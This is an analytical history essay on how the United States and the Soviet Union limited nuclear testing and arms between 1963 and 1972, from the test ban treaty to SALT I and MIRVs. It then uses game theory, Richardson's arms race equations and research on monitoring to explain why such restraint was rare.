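On 10 June Kennedy called for better relations with the Soviet Union in a speech at American University in Washington. He announced the coming talks and said the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The journalist Norman Cousins, who had met Khrushchev privately, influenced the text. Khrushchev called it the best speech by an American president since Roosevelt.

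On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, the measure most directly connected to the crisis. In October 1962, urgent messages had passed slowly through embassies, and the leaders had resorted to public broadcasts. In *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy (1962) answered the final Soviet message, which he had heard on the radio, before receiving its official text. The hotline opened on 30 August. It used teleprinters, not telephones, so that leaders could read and translate a message before replying.

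The hotline was easy to accept because it limited no weapons and needed no inspectors. It could not have reached B-59 or stopped the officers who shot down the U-2, but it could help leaders explain such an incident before the other side retaliated.

On 2 July, in East Berlin, Khrushchev removed the main obstacle to a treaty by proposing a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. He also accused the West of using inspections for spying, and when the envoys arrived in Moscow on 15 July, he withdrew his offer of inspections. Averell Harriman for the United States, Lord Hailsham for Britain and Andrei Gromyko, now the Soviet foreign minister, then finished a treaty in about ten days. They put aside Khrushchev's proposal for a non-aggression pact between the two alliances.

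### What the treaty banned and what Kennedy promised

The three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It banned nuclear weapon tests "or any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. According to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, countries could still test underground if no radioactive debris spread beyond their own territory. They could also keep designing, building and deploying weapons. The treaty did not provide for inspections, and each country would watch for violations with its own equipment. A country could withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, a clause that Washington wanted partly in case China tested.

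Kennedy still had to win over the Joint Chiefs, whose opposition could have defeated the treaty in the Senate. On 12 August they gave their support on four conditions:

1. The United States would carry out an aggressive programme of underground tests.
2. It would maintain its weapons laboratories so that they could keep improving its weapons.
3. It would stay ready to resume atmospheric tests if national security required it.
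4. It would improve its ability to detect foreign tests.

Kennedy accepted these safeguards, and on 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Keeping facilities ready for atmospheric tests cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion before Congress ended the programme in 1993, according to Burr and Montford. McNamara had told Kennedy in 1962 that a limited ban would let the United States continue testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. In the summer of 1963 he assured the West German chancellor that the treaty would leave America with atomic technology that the Soviets could never obtain. The treaty therefore appealed to Washington partly because it seemed to protect the American lead.

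### Cleaner air and more weapons

The treaty stopped its three original parties from testing in the banned environments, but it did not reduce their overall rate of testing. The table continues the two governments' published counts. "Above ground" includes a few tests in space and under water.

| Year | US tests above ground | US tests underground | Soviet tests above ground | Soviet tests underground |
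|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 39 | 57 | 78 | 1 |
| 1963 | 4 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| 1964 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 9 |
| 1966 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 18 |
| 1968 | 0 | 56 | 0 | 17 |
| 1970 | 0 | 39 | 0 | 16 |

From 1964 to 1970 the two superpowers together averaged about 60 tests a year. That was far fewer than in 1962, when testing was exceptionally heavy, but about the same as their average for 1959 to 1962, which includes most of the moratorium.

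The health benefit was large. United Nations scientists estimate that the world's average yearly radiation dose from fallout peaked in 1963 and has since fallen to about a twentieth of that level. Some exposure continued because earlier fallout remained in the environment and two countries outside the treaty added more. France carried out 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific by the mid-1970s, and China carried out 23 between 1964 and 1980.

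The arsenals also kept growing. The warhead figures below come from the official American series and the Norris and Kristensen estimates. The Soviet missile figures for 1962 and 1963 are later intelligence counts of launchers, and those for 1964 to 1967 come from Kahan and Long.

| Year | US warheads | Soviet warheads | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 25,540 | 3,322 | 38 |
| 1963 | 28,133 | 4,238 | 91 |
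| 1964 | 29,463 | 5,221 | About 200 |
| 1966 | 31,175 | 7,089 | 340 |
| 1967 | 31,255 | 8,339 | 730 |
| 1970 | 26,008 | 11,643 | More than 1,000 |

The treaty may have made a complete test ban harder to get. It reduced fallout, which gave the public less reason to press for one. After signing, the Soviet Union still argued that a comprehensive ban needed no inspections, while the United States still asked for seven.

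### Kuznetsov's warning and the Soviet build-up

Many histories of the Soviet build-up mention a warning that Kuznetsov supposedly gave John McCloy, Kennedy's negotiator on the details of the Soviet withdrawal from Cuba. Kuznetsov reportedly said that the Soviet Union would keep its agreement, but that the Americans would never again catch it in so weak a position. The story is plausible because the two men did meet for these talks, but its wording varies and it became public through American recollections years later. The Soviet records described by the Wilson Center include Kuznetsov's own reports on the negotiations, which would be better evidence if they contained the remark.

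Shevchenko provides some separate support. He remembered Kuznetsov telling Soviet colleagues that the country would "never tolerate such humiliation" again. He also recalled that in later years, whenever someone questioned the cost of the build-up, somebody else would say, "Remember Cuba?" His account is also a memoir, and he was a defector, but it describes a broader change of mood and does not depend on a single conversation with McCloy.

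The timing of the Soviet build-up suggests that the crisis sped it up but did not start it. Before the crisis, Soviet generals already wanted parity, and the country was developing better missiles. Afterward, Khrushchev deployed the existing SS-7 faster and pressed ahead with its successors, the SS-9 and SS-11, but refused to pay for the huge force that others wanted. Leonid Brezhnev and Alexei Kosygin, who removed him from power in October 1964, approved the major expansion in early 1965. Kahan and Long count the Cuban failure and his reluctance to spend more on the military among the reasons for his fall. The expansion would probably have happened without the crisis, though perhaps later or on a smaller scale.

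### How much the crisis contributed to the treaty

Responsible Statecraft argues that the missile crisis, together with other factors, led directly to the test ban. The best evidence is Khrushchev's December letter, in which he linked the crisis to a test ban and again offered inspections. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also says the crisis prompted the private letters that led to the Moscow talks. Both leaders had seen how easily they could lose control, and each had more reason to want a visible diplomatic success.

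But fear alone cannot explain the treaty's form or timing. Khrushchev kept rejecting a limited ban for months after the crisis, and the ban he then accepted dealt with fallout, which had worried the public since 1954, rather than with missiles near an enemy's border. The political scientists Robert Williams and Paul Viotti, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, call the treaty a direct response to concern about environmental damage. The United States had offered versions of it in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and the August 1962 text was close to the final one.

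Even so, the treaty was close only in the sense that negotiators knew what a workable bargain looked like. The obstacle was that Khrushchev insisted on a ban that covered underground tests but refused to allow enough inspections to satisfy Washington. The crisis helped only indirectly, by leading to another attempt at a comprehensive ban. When that failed, the limited treaty was the only one available. Khrushchev may also have found atmospheric tests easier to give up because his country had just conducted 138 tests in two years, nearly all of them above ground.

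China gave both governments another reason to agree. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and China worried him most. His advisers hoped a treaty would put pressure on Beijing, and they considered joint military action with Moscow against the Chinese programme. Harriman raised the Chinese bomb in Moscow, but Khrushchev did not respond to his hints. He said China would become "more restrained" once it had nuclear weapons.

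Khrushchev had his own quarrel with Mao. The test ban talks overlapped with bitter meetings in Moscow between Soviet leaders and a Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping. Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate China as the country that refused to cooperate on fallout. Gromyko's wife told the American ambassador that the treaty would let Moscow "call to account" the Chinese when they tested. This motive helps explain why Khrushchev changed course in July 1963, eight months after the missile crisis, as the split with Beijing worsened.

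The treaty did not stop China from testing a bomb on 16 October 1964, two days after Khrushchev lost power. France had refused to sign even after Kennedy hinted at help with its weapons. American analysts had warned in February 1963 that a test ban alone would not be a major barrier to new nuclear powers, though they thought it would make other measures easier.

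## How the growth ended, 1964–1972

The American nuclear stockpile peaked in 1967, five years before the superpowers signed their first agreement limiting strategic weapons. The United States had already decided on its own to stop at about a thousand ICBMs. The Soviet Union kept building until it had more. In 1972 the two governments agreed to freeze the number of missile launchers and to give up nearly all missile defence, but they did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry.

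### How McNamara decided what was enough

In November 1963 the Pentagon still planned to build 1,200 Minuteman missiles. *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Bundy, November 22* reported that Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, seemed to think 950 could do almost the same job. By the end of 1964 McNamara had lowered the goal to 1,000. With 54 larger Titan missiles, this made 1,054 ICBMs, the most the United States ever had.

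McNamara needed a way to tell the armed services when to stop expanding their strategic forces. He explained his test to President Johnson in December 1964, in the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*. The test was whether the United States could absorb a surprise attack and still kill about 25 percent of the Soviet population and destroy more than two-thirds of Soviet industry. He called this "assured destruction" and admitted that nobody could say precisely how much damage would deter an attack.

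The table gives the Pentagon's estimates for one-megaton warheads that reach Soviet cities. The last column follows from the second.

| Warheads delivered | Population killed | Industry destroyed | Extra population killed per additional 100 warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 50% | 11 points |
| 200 | 19% | 65% | 8 points |
| 400 | 28% | 74% | 4.5 points |
| 800 | 39% | 77% | 2.75 points |
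| 1,200 | 45% | 79% | 1.5 points |
| 1,600 | 49% | 80% | 1 point |

The curve flattens because each additional warhead has to be aimed at a smaller city. The 50 largest Soviet cities held 52 percent of the country's industry, and the next 150 held only another 21 percent. Beyond about 850 warheads, planners would have been targeting towns of fewer than 20,000 people.

On these figures, about 330 delivered warheads would have met both parts of the test, and McNamara usually spoke of 400. The force had to be larger than that because some missiles would fail or be lost in a Soviet attack. The Pentagon calculated that any one of three forces would be enough: 540 Minuteman missiles, 640 Polaris missiles, or 160 B-52 bombers. The United States was going to have more than the required number of each. Assured destruction gave McNamara a reason to stop, but it does not explain why he stopped as high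 as 1,000, a total that owed much to earlier bargaining within the government.

The standard was also flexible. By 1968 the Pentagon required the death of only 20 to 25 percent of the population and the loss of half of industry. Its newer estimates, reprinted by the State Department's Office of the Historian, suggested that 200 warheads would be enough. Admiral Arleigh Burke had put the number at 232 in 1957, according to Brookings' *How Much Was Enough*.

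McNamara's better argument against more missiles was that they could not protect the United States. Once the country could retaliate, extra missiles were useful mainly for destroying Soviet weapons before they were launched. According to a government paper published by the Office of the Historian, even 1,950 Minuteman missiles and $80 billion worth of defences would not have kept American casualties below 30 million by 1969, and the Soviet Union would probably have responded by building more weapons.

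Cost was also a factor. For the financial years 1967 to 1971, the services proposed spending $50.5 billion on strategic forces, and McNamara recommended $27.3 billion, according to the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965). Johnson wanted to fund his Great Society social reforms, and the Vietnam War was becoming expensive.

Assured destruction was a test for budgets, but the military did not plan to fight that way. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, concludes from declassified records that American war plans had concentrated on Soviet military targets since the early 1950s. These targets far outnumbered large cities, so the armed forces still had a use for more warheads after McNamara stopped adding missiles.

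The limit on ICBMs also had little direct effect on the total stockpile, which fell from 31,255 warheads in 1967 to 26,008 in 1970. The United States had only 1,710 long-range missiles on land and at sea. Most of its warheads were bombs or belonged to shorter-range and defensive weapons, and most of the decline must have come from those. McNamara's plan to retire 345 older B-52s and all 80 B-58 bombers probably contributed.

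### The production cuts of April 1964

On 20 April 1964 Johnson and Khrushchev announced at the same hour that their countries would make less material for bombs. Johnson said that, counting earlier reductions, American output would fall by 20 percent for plutonium and 40 percent for enriched uranium. Khrushchev promised to stop building two large plutonium reactors and to make substantially less uranium for weapons over the next several years. They signed no treaty, and neither country could inspect the other's plants. The Office of the Historian's *Summary* of the period's diplomacy notes that in their letters the two leaders congratulated themselves on the cuts.

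The United States gave up little by making the cuts. Johnson had announced the first of them in January without waiting for Moscow, saying that the country should not stockpile arms beyond its needs. The cuts had no visible effect on the number of weapons. The United States added about 1,800 warheads between 1964 and 1967, and the Soviet Union more than doubled its stockpile between 1964 and 1970. The two governments had shown that they could take matching steps without a treaty, but they had chosen a step that would do little harm to either if the other cheated.

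### The Soviet build-up and the lunch at Glassboro

*The Great Society and the Politics of Assured Destruction, 1963–1966* argues that McNamara's policy assumed the Soviet Union would not try to match the United States, because it could already destroy America in retaliation. This seemed plausible in mid-1965, when the United States had 854 ICBMs and the Soviet Union had 224. But the Pentagon's forecasts of Soviet ICBMs for 1970, which were 400 to 700 in late 1964 and 500 to 800 a year later, were too low, as the actual number in 1970 was more than 1,000.

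McNamara understood part of the reason. In late 1966 he wrote, in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, that the Soviets seemed to see American forces as a potential first-strike threat. They were protecting their new SS-11 missiles by putting them in hardened silos spread far apart. A summary of the memorandum, which State Department officials circulated that November and the National Security Archive has published, called the result a secure second-strike force. Fear of a first strike explains why the Soviets wanted better-protected missiles, but they did not need a thousand of them to retaliate. Since the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet leaders had also wanted equality for its own sake.

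The Soviet Union was also building a missile defence around Moscow, and American generals wanted one for their own cities. McNamara thought such defences would only lead the other side to add missiles. In his 1965 memorandum to Johnson, he estimated that a Soviet first strike in 1975 would kill 130 to 135 million Americans. A $28 billion programme with missile defences for 20 cities would reduce deaths to between 80 and 95 million. If the Soviet Union responded with about twice as many ICBMs and a defence of its own, deaths would rise to between 105 and 110 million, and the United States would have to spend nearly $12 billion more to keep its ability to retaliate.

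Johnson brought McNamara to Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967 to make this case to Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* summarises the exchanges. Kosygin replied that offensive weapons had done much more than missile defences to cause tension. He was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had pointed out that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones, and he called this a commercial approach. McNamara and Johnson told him they wanted to limit offensive weapons as well, which was what Kosygin said he wanted. Two days later Johnson asked when and where the two sides could meet to discuss it. Kosygin said he saw little prospect of progress while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled.

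McNamara may have failed partly because of the setting. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, said privately that August that the large audience had inhibited McNamara, who should have spoken to Kosygin alone, according to a record published by the National Security Archive. Dobrynin also hinted that the Soviet military had been fighting an agreement within the government. But the two sides also disagreed on the substance. The *NAC ABM Briefing* (1967), prepared for NATO allies that March, reported that Soviet experts had heard the case against missile defence for years and understood it well enough to publish rebuttals.

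In June 1968 Kosygin finally agreed to talks on both kinds of weapon. Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia on 20 August, the day before Johnson was to announce a summit. After winning the election that November, Nixon let Moscow know that he objected to a meeting before he took office. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in Helsinki in November 1969.

### What the 1972 agreements limited

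Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two missile defence sites, one for its capital and one for a field of ICBMs, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 the two countries reduced this to one site each. The other agreement, usually called SALT I, froze missile launchers for five years. The United States could keep 1,054 ICBMs and have up to 710 missiles on submarines. The Soviet Union could keep about 1,600 ICBMs and have up to 950 submarine missiles. The agreement did not limit bombers, of which the United States had many more.

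According to *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001), Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, initially wanted a limited missile defence system rather than a ban, and also hoped to trade the system for Soviet concessions on missiles. But Congress disliked the cost and doubted the technology, and in August 1969 the Senate approved the system only on the vice president's casting vote. When American negotiators offered to limit defences to the two capitals, probably expecting a refusal, the Soviet delegation was interested. Soviet leaders had been losing confidence in their own system, and CIA analysts thought they had cut back Moscow's defences because they recognised that a determined attack could overwhelm those defences.

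Neither agreement required inspectors. Each side would check the other's compliance with its own satellites and other equipment, known as "national technical means", and both promised not to interfere with this equipment or hide launchers. This method of verification largely determined what the negotiators could limit, because a satellite could photograph a silo, or a submarine under construction, but not the number of warheads inside a missile.

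### More warheads on the same missiles

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, carries several warheads and can send each to a different target. McNamara recommended them in the same 1966 memorandum in which he held Minuteman at 1,000. He wanted them on 400 of those missiles, and on the new Poseidon missiles that would replace Polaris on 31 submarines. Each submarine carried 16 missiles, and each Poseidon carried about 10 warheads:

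31 submarines × 16 missiles × 10 warheads = 4,960 warheads

With one warhead per missile, the same submarines could have attacked 496 targets. The next table compares the whole missile force of 1968 with that of 1985. The counts come from McNamara's memorandum and *Reducing U.S. and Soviet nuclear arsenals* (Feiveson, Ullman and von Hippel, 1985). Some Polaris missiles released three warheads over a single target, and the table counts each group of three as one warhead.

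| American force | Missiles, 1968 | Warheads, 1968 | Missiles, 1985 | Warheads, 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 1,054 | 1,054 | 1,023 | 2,126 |
| Submarine missiles | 656 | 656 | 690 | 5,728 |
| Total | 1,710 | 1,710 | 1,713 | 7,854 |

The United States had three more missiles and more than four times as many warheads. *Cold War to Code War* (2024), by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for international limits on AI, credits SALT with helping to slow the arms race. That is fair for launchers and missile defences, but the negotiators did not limit warheads, the part of the competition that was then growing fastest.

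The United States and the Soviet Union could have limited MIRVs, the separately targeted warheads carried on a single missile, by banning flight tests. Satellites could not count warheads, but each side could observe the other's missile flights, and a country was unlikely to rely on MIRVs that it had never tested. In 1970 each government proposed a ban that it could expect the other to refuse. The American proposal banned testing and deployment and required on-site inspection. The United States had already tested MIRVs and the Soviet Union had not, so a test ban would have preserved an American lead. The Soviet counter-proposal banned production and deployment but allowed testing, and it did not provide for on-site inspection.

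Kissinger had opposed a MIRV ban from the start. In May 1969 he advised Nixon that a ban would leave the United States with too few warheads to retaliate after a Soviet attack. The Pentagon had justified MIRVs largely as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The ABM Treaty removed most of that justification, but the United States kept installing MIRVs.

### Whether the Soviet Union had to catch up first

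People often say that Moscow would negotiate only once it had caught up, an idea that already appears in the title of a 1968 commentary, *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity*. There is good evidence for a version of this claim. In January 1964 Johnson proposed a verified freeze on strategic missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union turned it down when it had about 200 ICBMs, then signed a freeze eight years later, when it had about 1,600.

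Soviet leaders agreed to talk before they had reached equality. Kosygin told Johnson in early 1967 that he was willing to discuss strategic weapons, and he agreed to formal negotiations in 1968. His country still had fewer ICBMs than the United States and far fewer missiles at sea, though he could see that parity was coming. Moscow had also accepted the 1963 test ban and the 1964 production cuts when its forces were far weaker. It seems to have insisted on rough equality only for agreements that would fix the size of its forces and so make any inferiority permanent.

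The American position also changed. By the late 1960s the United States had stopped adding launchers while the Soviet Union was adding hundreds a year, so a freeze would mainly restrain the Soviet side. Kosygin had named the Vietnam War as an obstacle, and he agreed to arms talks shortly after Johnson restricted the bombing of North Vietnam and peace talks opened in Paris. These developments in the war could also explain his decision.

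A wish for détente, or better relations, explains the timing of the agreement better than satellites do. Satellites made the agreement possible, but American ones had been finding Soviet launchers since 1961. Nixon and Kissinger wanted Soviet help over Vietnam and the Middle East. Kosygin had domestic reasons to save money, and according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he told Johnson at Glassboro about the demands on his budget.

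A less convincing explanation is that both sides stopped because second-strike forces had made extra weapons useless. McNamara held this view, and it is the best rationale for the ABM Treaty, since a country without missile defences cannot expect to escape retaliation. Yet Kissinger worried in 1969 that a ban on missile defence would strengthen Soviet retaliation and so weaken a president's resolve in a crisis. Feiveson and his co-authors also point out that neither country seriously tried to make do with a small retaliatory force.

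Two scholars have recently concluded that SALT was partly a way of continuing the competition. In *Competitive Arms Control* (2022), the historian John Maurer shows that some of Nixon's officials wanted cooperation, while others wanted to limit missile numbers, where the Soviet Union was strong, and leave the United States free to use its lead in technology. The political scientist Brendan Rittenhouse Green argues in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020) that American leaders never fully believed in a stable stalemate and used arms control to move the race from quantity to quality. The treatment of MIRVs supports their conclusion. Missile defence fits it less well, because Nixon gave up a programme he had wanted, largely under pressure from Congress.

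If the aim was to preserve an American advantage, it worked only for a while. The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in 1973, and its larger ICBMs could carry more warheads than American ones. By 1985 it had 6,420 warheads on its ICBMs, three times the American number. Officials in Washington had by then spent a decade worrying that Soviet warheads could destroy the Minuteman missiles in their silos.

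## What the nuclear cases share, and why restraint was rare

The two superpowers limited their nuclear programmes late and narrowly, and in three of the seven main episodes between 1945 and 1972 they stopped nothing.

| Episode | Risk shock | What stopped | What continued | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International control, 1945–1949 | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Nothing | Both bomb programmes | – |
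| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–1955 | First Soviet fission test | Nothing | Fission and hydrogen bomb work on both sides | – |
| Bomber and missile gaps, 1955–1961 | Moscow air display, then Sputnik | Nothing | The American missile programme, even after the gap proved false | – |
| Fallout and moratorium, 1954–1961 | Bravo | All tests by three countries | Warhead production and missile flights | 2 years 10 months |
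| Accidents and false alarms, 1958–1968 | Dropped, burned and lost bombs | Armed airborne alert flights, in 1968 | Warhead production, and armed bombers on the ground | Open-ended |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962–1963 | A near-war | Tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Underground tests and the growth of both arsenals | Open-ended |
| End of the growth, 1964–1972 | None sudden; a steady Soviet build-up | New missile launchers and most missile defences | More warheads on each missile | 5 years for launchers, 30 for defences |

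### Rival advances and shared dangers

In the early cases, news of a rival's progress led to more building. The first Soviet test set off the American hydrogen bomb programme, and Sputnik led to a larger American missile force. The 1958 halt in testing grew out of a shared danger, radioactive fallout. Fallout from American tests reached American children, and a government could reduce it without admitting that its rival was ahead.

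Governments mostly chose restraint that required little sacrifice. They fitted locks to warheads, opened a hotline, and gave up tests that they could carry out underground instead. No shock led either side to cap its total number of warheads.

The contrast between rival advances and shared dangers has exceptions. Hiroshima revealed a danger to every country, but no limits followed. The Soviet missile build-up of the late 1960s was a rival's advance, yet it ended in a cap, partly because the United States had already stopped adding launchers. The Cuban missile crisis was both kinds of shock. Both leaders had come close to war, and Soviet leaders had also seen how weak their position was. A test ban and a faster Soviet missile programme followed.

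### When stopping is the better choice

One explanation comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose. Suppose the American and Soviet governments must each decide whether to stop a weapons programme. The payoffs below are invented. Higher numbers are better, and the American payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Soviet Union stops | Soviet Union continues |
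|---|---|---|
| **United States stops** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **United States continues** | 10, 0 | 4, 4 |

If the Soviet Union stops, the United States gets a payoff of 10 by continuing and 8 by stopping. If the Soviet Union continues, the United States gets 4 by continuing and 0 by stopping. The United States does better to continue in either case. The same is true of the Soviet Union, so in this Prisoner's Dilemma both continue and get 4 each, when they could have had 8 each by stopping. Trust alone does not solve the problem, because a government that was certain its rival would stop would still continue.

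Now suppose that each programme also creates a danger that leaves each country worse off by 3, whichever of them runs it. Two programmes then leave each country worse off by 6.

| | Soviet Union stops | Soviet Union continues |
|---|---|---|
| **United States stops** | 8, 8 | −3, 7 |
| **United States continues** | 7, −3 | −2, −2 |

The United States now does better to stop if the Soviet Union stops, by 8 to 7. If the Soviet Union continues, the United States still does slightly better to continue. Theorists call this game a Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a rabbit. Both governments want to stop, but only if they are confident enough about each other. If *d* is the cost of the danger from each programme, stopping is better when the chance that the rival will stop is greater than:

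(4 − *d*) ÷ 2

At a danger of 3, stopping is better for each side only if it is more than 50 percent sure that the rival will stop too. At 2 or less, no degree of confidence is enough, and above 4, stopping is better whatever the rival does.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, used these two games to ask what makes cooperation between states more likely. He thought the fear of being exploited, which here means being the only side to stop, did the most to drive the security dilemma. One of his examples is the dispute over the hydrogen bomb. The two camps disagreed about how bad it would be to stop alone, which has a payoff of 0 in the first table. If America's fission bombs raised that payoff to 3, any danger above 2 would have made stopping the better choice whatever the Soviet Union did.

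The same reasoning helps explain why the two kinds of shock had different effects. A rival's advance makes stopping alone look worse, while a shared danger lowers the payoff of every outcome except the one in which both sides stop. Fallout fits the description of a shared danger well, because each country's tests added to a common total. Warheads fit it less well, since many officials thought a larger arsenal made war less likely and so saw little shared danger in building one.

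Governments may also misjudge the payoffs or overlook a possible outcome. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared the results if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but never considered what would happen if neither did. Truman's advisers nearly made the same mistake in January 1950, when none of them argued for a mutual ban on hydrogen bomb tests.

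Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, surveyed American senators and people standing in for Soviet leaders. He concluded that the nuclear race was a "perceptual dilemma", in which each side preferred mutual disarmament but believed the other preferred to be the only one armed. The use of stand-ins weakens the evidence about Soviet views, and a survey from the 1980s cannot show what Stalin wanted. His crash programme suggests that he would have continued even if he had been sure the Americans would hold back.

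The payoff tables also reduce a long rivalry to a single choice. Each government could watch the other and resume if the other did, which made stopping first less dangerous. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that neither game is usually an adequate model of international conflict, and that theorists need better models of how states enforce agreements. The payoff model is least helpful for the American missile build-up after September 1961. Officials had just learned from intelligence that restraint would be much safer than they had feared, but they kept their plans.

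### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began writing equations about the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the pair that he applied to arms races:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *x* and *y* are the two countries' levels of arms, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which those levels change. The terms with *k* and *l* are each country's reaction to the other's arms. The terms with *a* and *b* are a brake, which Richardson attributed to fatigue and expense, though it could be stretched to include fear of the weapons themselves. The constants *g* and *h* stand for grievances, which lead a country to arm even if its rival has no weapons.

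If the two countries are alike and the brake is stronger than the reaction, both settle at the same level:

*x* = *y* = *g* ÷ (*a* − *k*)

The next table uses invented numbers, with the grievance fixed at 10.

| Effect of a shock | Reaction (*k*) | Brake (*a*) | Level of arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 0.40 | 0.50 | Settles at 100 |
| More fear of the rival | 0.45 | 0.50 | Settles at 200 |
| More fear of the weapons or their cost | 0.40 | 0.55 | Settles at 67 |
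| More of both | 0.45 | 0.55 | Settles at 100 |
| Much more fear of the rival | 0.60 | 0.50 | Never settles; grows from 100 to about 440 in ten years |

A small increase in how strongly each side reacts to the other's weapons can double the final level of arms, and an equal increase in restraint can cancel that effect. The Cuban crisis may have strengthened both the reaction and the restraint.

The equations also help explain why a pause might not last. If both countries disarmed completely but kept their grievances, *x* and *y* would immediately start growing from zero, at the rates *g* and *h*. According to the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, Richardson concluded that mutual disarmament "without satisfaction" would not be permanent. The test moratorium had a similar weakness, because it stopped the explosions but left the dispute over Berlin unsettled and the Soviet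 Union still wanting to catch up.

Richardson tested his model on the defence budgets of four European powers before the First World War. Their combined spending rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. He plotted its growth against its level, and the points lay almost on a straight line, as the model predicted. The slope meant that reaction was stronger than the brake, so spending would keep accelerating. But he had only four points, and he had assumed that the two alliances reacted identically.

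Equations of this kind have done poorly in later tests. Smith concludes that there is little evidence of stable ones in data on military spending or forces. India and Pakistan seemed to fit from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship broke down at about the time both went nuclear. *Arms Race Modeling* examined twelve supposed arms races and found that in most of them the two sides' spending was statistically independent. Even a good fit would not prove that two countries were reacting to each other, because each could build faster every year for purely domestic reasons.

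The American and Soviet data also fit the model poorly. *Reply to Smith* (2009), from an academic exchange about such tests, points out that the United States produced many missiles when Soviet forces were small and few or none when they were large, and concludes that the United States could not have been reacting to Soviet forces. But in the late 1950s American officials were reacting to forecasts of hundreds of Soviet missiles, which would not appear in data on the handful that existed. This defence of the model does not work for 1967, when the United States stopped adding ICBMs while the Soviet Union was rapidly building more.

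The evidence that the United States and the Soviet Union reacted to each other's arms also varies by weapon type. Aboughoushe (1992), in *A micro approach to mathematical arms race analysis*, acknowledges that most earlier studies attributed American and Soviet arms mainly to domestic causes. With a more elaborate model, he found that the two countries did react to each other in ICBM warheads from 1960 to 1971 and in submarine warheads from 1972 to 1987, but not in total strategic warheads. Richardson's equations, which he described as showing "what people would do if they did not stop to think", are therefore better for sorting the possible effects of a shock than for forecasting.

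### Inspections that reassure and expose

Neither model explains how a government could find out whether its rival had stopped. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Arming is expensive, so two rivals should be able to agree on the outcome it would produce and save the money. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why they fail, because a country could let inspectors see everything. But inspectors who can confirm that a base has no banned weapons can also learn how to attack it.

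In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. A workable deal has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must be good enough to make cheating a bad gamble, and it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. Leaving out the discount they apply to future gains, the condition for deterring secret cheating is:

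chance of exposure × value of the deal ≥ chance of success × gain from the new weapon − cost of trying

Suppose a secret effort costs 2 and has a 10 percent chance of success in a year, the new weapon would bring a gain of 100, and the deal is worth 20. The right-hand side is then 10 percent of 100, minus 2, or 8, so the chance of exposure must be at least 8/20, or 40 percent. Success provides 10 points of this, because a state that gets a new weapon wants others to know. Monitoring must provide the other 30 points by catching at least a third of the efforts that have not yet succeeded. A deal is possible if the monitored state could safely allow inspections that catch up to half of those efforts, but if it could safely allow only a quarter to be caught, no level of inspection satisfies both sides.

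If monitoring carried no risk of exposure, a deal would always be possible in this model, however tempting it was to cheat. States could monitor each other perfectly, so a state would know at once if its rival broke the agreement and would be no worse off than without one. A stronger temptation to cheat still means that a deal needs more monitoring. Limiting a technically advanced country to a hundred nuclear weapons requires less monitoring than limiting it to none, since a few hidden bombs matter more when nobody else has any. The plans of 1946 aimed at zero, which made them unusually hard to monitor.

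Coe and Vaynman test their argument on three periods:

- Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and which spies could easily see. They failed to limit armies and aircraft. Britain refused the inspections this would have required, partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material were.
- In the 1990s Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors although it had suspended its programmes by 1996. The office responsible for hiding the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had placed its own people in earlier inspection teams.
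- During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that they could monitor without inspectors. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was an exception. American engineers had designed a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the details of a permitted one.

These rivalries account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The figure measures the size of the arms races, but not how much of the spending continued because of the trade-off.

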